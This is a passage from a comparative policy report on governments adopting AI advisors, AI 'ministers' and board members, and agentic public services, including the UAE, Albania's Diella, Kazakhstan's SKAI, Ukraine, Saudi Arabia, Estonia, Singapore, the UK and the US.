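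Sheikh Mohammed also made a claim about scale in April, when he said the project would make the UAE the first government to run on autonomous systems to such an extent, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*. Nobody can check this until the project has moved a large share of services to those systems. Abu Dhabi, one of the UAE's emirates, had already set a goal of becoming the world's first AI-enabled government by 2027, so it could get there before the federal government.

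### Leaders who ask AI for advice

In March 2023 Nicolae Ciucă, then Romania's prime minister, introduced an AI called ION as his honorary adviser. It was supposed to read what Romanians wrote on social media and report their wishes to the government. Ciucă left office that June, and ION seems to have had no visible effect on policy. ION was launched more than two years before the UAE announced an AI member for its Cabinet.

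Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, drew more criticism for a simpler use of AI. In August 2025 he told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, for example on what other countries had done or whether the government should think the complete opposite. Asking about the opposite view is close to arguing the other side, which reduced bias in the death penalty experiment.

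Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, warned against giving such tools sensitive information. Kristersson's spokesman replied that Kristersson did not do this. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said "We didn't vote for ChatGPT" and worried that a leader who uses AI for simple things will become overconfident in it.

The UAE addresses Fischer-Hübner's concern better than Sweden did, because the Cabinet AI Advisor is meant to protect confidential papers and use approved sources. Dignum's objection applies more strongly to the UAE, because its ministers are supposed to get an AI assessment of every subject before them, while Kristersson chose when to use a chatbot.

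In 2025 the magazine New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain the questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The UAE appears to have no general federal law that would let a journalist do the same.

The clearest example of a cabinet-like body meeting with a system built for it is still the September session of Abu Dhabi's Executive Council.

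### Albania's minister for procurement

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI called Diella as minister for public procurement in September 2025, and promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's services portal. The president's decree on the new Cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), but did not list Diella as a minister. Under the constitution only humans can be ministers, so Diella cannot vote in the Cabinet despite its title.

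*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Diella was still a chatbot in February 2026. That month it won an innovation award at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. At the time, the actor Anila Bisha was suing the Albanian government for €1 million. She said she had licensed her face and voice for an online assistant for one year, and that nobody had told her they would be used for a minister. The government rejects her claim.

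In about September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set the goal of using AI in procurement by the following autumn, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. The same agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports that Rama later said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers and help to write specifications and evaluate bids, but people would still make the decisions. In November a second assistant, called Gjoni, was reported to be joining Diella in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, from the news site 24 Orë. More than a year after its appointment, Diella was not known to have helped award any contract.

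Rama's own figures suggest ordinary reforms have done far more. The share of procedures in which officials negotiated directly with a supplier, without a competition, fell from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the past year.

The agency that developed Diella, Albania's AI minister, is under criminal investigation. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. A court put some of them under house arrest in December 2025. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director but not indicted them, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders. But an AI can't make procurement incorruptible if the people who maintain it are corrupt, because they could change which bids it favours.

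### Kazakhstan's AI board member

Kazakhstan went further than Albania in one respect, by giving its AI a vote. On 26 September 2025, the sovereign fund Samruk-Kazyna, which controls many of the country's largest oil, uranium, rail and power companies, elected an AI called SKAI to its board. Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI can vote on strategy, finance and governance. It runs on a Kazakh language model inside the country and analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025).

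SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of the year, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The meeting it missed may have been held before the system was ready. A presidential official who joined the board in December missed all three of the meetings he was due to attend. The fund's account of the year lists SKAI's attendance but not its votes, and does not include SKAI in the directors' biographies.

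The board decides by simple majority, so the effect of SKAI's vote depends on the number of human directors. Until 20 December 2025 there were six, and SKAI could have broken a three-three tie. With seven, it could only turn a four-three vote into a tie. The board had eight members again in May 2026, according to KASE's stock exchange notice *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), and that total probably includes SKAI. But the prime minister chairs the board, so close votes may be rare.

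The fund has also been turning SKAI into a wider system that gives the fund live production and financial data from its companies. Four companies had joined when the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, described the plan in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*. The data may prove more useful than the vote, because a board needs to see companies' figures to supervise them.

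On 11 November 2026 the authorities detained Zhakupov and the head of the national railway on suspicion of a corruption offence. On 1 December President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency", and the government appointed a new chief executive (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*). Tokayev also criticised ineffective boards. He pointed out that the fund writes its own procurement rules, does the buying and checks its own compliance (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*).

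No public evidence links SKAI to the alleged offence, and the conduct may predate SKAI. However, after the fund had had an AI director for a year, its own president did not consider the board effective. The UAE's Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority has a conflict of interest similar to the fund's.

### Agents in public services

Ukraine has the strongest claim to have been first with a working national agent. In September 2025, 18 months before Mira is due to open, it began a public test of Diia.AI on its services portal. The first service was a small task, but the agent completes it. A user requests an income certificate in conversation and then receives it.

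**Saudi Arabia** is the UAE's closest competitor. On 25 November 2026, two days after Sheikh Mohammed unveiled Mira, the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, announced an AI agent for every citizen, resident and visitor. It is due in the Tawakkalna app in February 2027, a month before Mira, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Madina's *وزير الاتصالات* (2026). People will be able to ask for services aloud in their own dialect. These include passport renewal, vaccinations and school registration, according to the software company iFynx's comparison of official statements, *UAE Mira vs Saudi AI Assistant* (2026).

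Saudi Arabia has disclosed a trial with 500 users, more than the UAE has disclosed about Mira. But Tawakkalna has more than 36 million users (Hassan, 2026, *Tawakkalna app expands daily digital services for more than 36 million users*), so the trial covers about one in 72,000 of the app's users. No results appear to be public.

Alswaha also said that 85 per cent of government services were already fully automated. If that applies to the more than 1,800 services he mentioned, at least 1,530 are automated, while the UAE's federal target amounts to about 817 services. Most of the Saudi services probably run on ordinary software rather than agents, though applicants may not notice the difference. If the UAE counted ordinary automation as agentic, Saudi Arabia would already have exceeded the UAE's target.

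**Estonia** has automated several government services without agents. When parents register a birth, the state works out which family benefits they qualify for and sends them an offer to confirm. Software also makes some decisions on tax and unemployment insurance, under laws that expressly allow it. Estonia's national AI assistant, Bürokratt, was meant to handle all public services in one conversation, much like Mira. But by 2025, several years after the project began, it mostly answered questions on public bodies' websites. Mira could easily meet the same difficulty, since each service needs its own connection and rules.

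**Singapore** has concentrated on AI tools for its own staff. Public officers share an AI assistant, Pair, and have used another tool to build thousands of small bots for their own work. The government started testing agents with Google in 2025. In January 2026 it published a voluntary framework for agentic AI, which advises organisations to limit what each agent can access and to name the people who are responsible for it. The government has published more about how to control agents than about how well its own agents perform.

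**The United Kingdom** is moving more slowly than the UAE but publishes more of its results. In 2025 it announced that it would test agents for tasks such as finding a job, with a possible national rollout from late 2027. In January 2026 it chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for jobseekers. In an earlier test of a chatbot for the government website, nearly 70 per cent of users found the answers useful, but some answers were wrong. The government published both findings and did more work before a wider release. It also published weak results from its evaluations of office assistants.

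**The United States** has no single national programme, but it probably uses AI in more places than any other government compared here. Federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses in 2024. In December 2025 the Food and Drug Administration offered AI agents to all its staff for work such as reviews and inspections. Since January 2026 Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, has used AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Only a clinician can refuse approval, but the companies running the system earn a share of the savings, so they have a reason to seek refusals.

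White House rules from 2025 require agencies to test high-impact AI before use, maintain human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies can obtain waivers, and a later president could withdraw the rules. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, audits how agencies use AI. The UAE has announced no equivalent audits by a body outside its executive.

### What Abu Dhabi and Dubai have delivered

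The two largest emirates provide the best evidence on whether the UAE can meet its target. In January 2025, Abu Dhabi adopted a strategy to become an "AI-native" government by 2027, with a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion). It plans to automate all its processes, move entirely to a sovereign cloud and introduce more than 200 AI tools. Its Tamm platform already handles renewals and payments automatically, which puts Abu Dhabi ahead of the federal government in letting software act on its own.

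Abu Dhabi's deadline also comes before the federal government's. If the emirate publishes how many processes it has automated and how often they fail, the federal government will have a useful comparison before April 2028. So far, official accounts have covered the number of services more than mistakes.

Dubai has completed a digital programme with a fixed deadline. In 2018 it set out to remove paper from government transactions, and in December 2021 it declared this complete across 45 entities. It reported saving more than 336 million sheets of paper, 1.3 billion dirhams and 14 million working hours. These are the government's own figures, but they show that a ruler's deadline can make many departments change at once. However, paper was an easier target than agentic AI, because it is simple to check whether an office still prints a form.

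Dubai's newer plan, a two-year effort launched in May 2026, aims to move the emirate's private sector to agentic AI through training, incubators and investment funds, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai’s private sector*. The announcement sets no target for how many companies will make the change. The government can order its own departments to adopt agents, but most businesses will adopt them only if doing so is profitable.

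### The systems side by side

The table gives the latest stage known for each system. "None known" in the evaluation column means no public measure of accuracy or errors.

| System | Role | Power to act | Stage | Published evaluation | Legal remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE Cabinet AI Advisor | Advises ministers | Recommends | Approved September 2026 | None known | None against the advice itself |
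| UAE federal agents and Mira | Office work and services | Mostly assist staff; Mira is to file applications | First agents launched; Mira due March 2027 | None known | Complaint or court |
| Abu Dhabi's Tamm | Services | Renews and pays automatically | In use | None known | Complaint or court |
| Albania's Diella | Minister in name | None over tenders | Chatbot; procurement role in preparation | None known | Bidders can appeal against awards |
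| Kazakhstan's SKAI | Board member | One vote | In use since late 2025 | Attendance only | Applies to the human directors |
| Ukraine's Diia.AI | Services | Issues certificates | Public test from September 2025 | None known | Complaint or court |
| Saudi assistant | Services | Is to carry out requests | Trial with 500 users | None known | Administrative courts |
| Estonia | Services | Software decides some cases; the assistant mostly answers questions | In use | None known for the assistant | EU data rights, appeal and court |
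| Singapore | Staff tools | Mostly assists | Staff tools in use; agents in tests | Mainly usage and time saved | Court; the main data law excludes public agencies |
| United Kingdom | Staff tools and advice to the public | Mostly assists | Pilots | Several, including poor results | Human review of automated decisions, and court |
| United States | Many separate uses | Varies by agency | In use | Lists of uses and outside audits | Agency appeal and court |

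### Why the programmes differ

The UAE has the advantage of a small federal government, with about 80,000 employees. The UK's civil service has more than 500,000, and the US government has about two million civilians. A minister in Abu Dhabi can gather the senior officials of every federal entity in one hall. But the comparison also makes the UAE's programme look bigger than it is, because the individual emirates run many of the services that people use most. Half of the federal government is therefore a much smaller share of the whole state than half of Singapore's government would be.

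Central control helps a government start quickly. The UAE's Prime Minister can set one deadline for every ministry, while a British or American leader has to deal with a legislature, an opposition and departments with their own budgets. But control does not guarantee results. Kazakhstan's presidents have had great power over the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, yet Smolina describes reforms since 2014 that largely failed. Estonia built some of the world's most automated services without such control, under coalition governments and with a free press.

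The emirates' ambitions depend more on money than simple automation does. Abu Dhabi's 13 billion dirhams come to over 4 billion a year, equal to nearly 5 per cent of the 2026 federal budget. Few governments could spend that much on digital systems for one region. But Estonia, which is much less wealthy, automates birth benefits mainly by using registers that share data and rules simple enough for software to apply.

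Legal limits explain much of the difference in what governments publish. British departments must describe many of their algorithms in public records, and American agencies must list their uses of AI. For much of their data, Estonians can look up which public bodies have viewed it. The UAE could introduce all three measures without giving up its deadline. Singapore is a partial exception among the democracies compared here, because its main data protection law, like the UAE's, does not cover public agencies.

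Estonia's parliament had to specify which decisions software may make, which takes longer than passing a Cabinet resolution. But such a law does not always slow automation down, because officials know what they are allowed to automate. An applicant who gets a wrong decision also has a published rule to cite in court.
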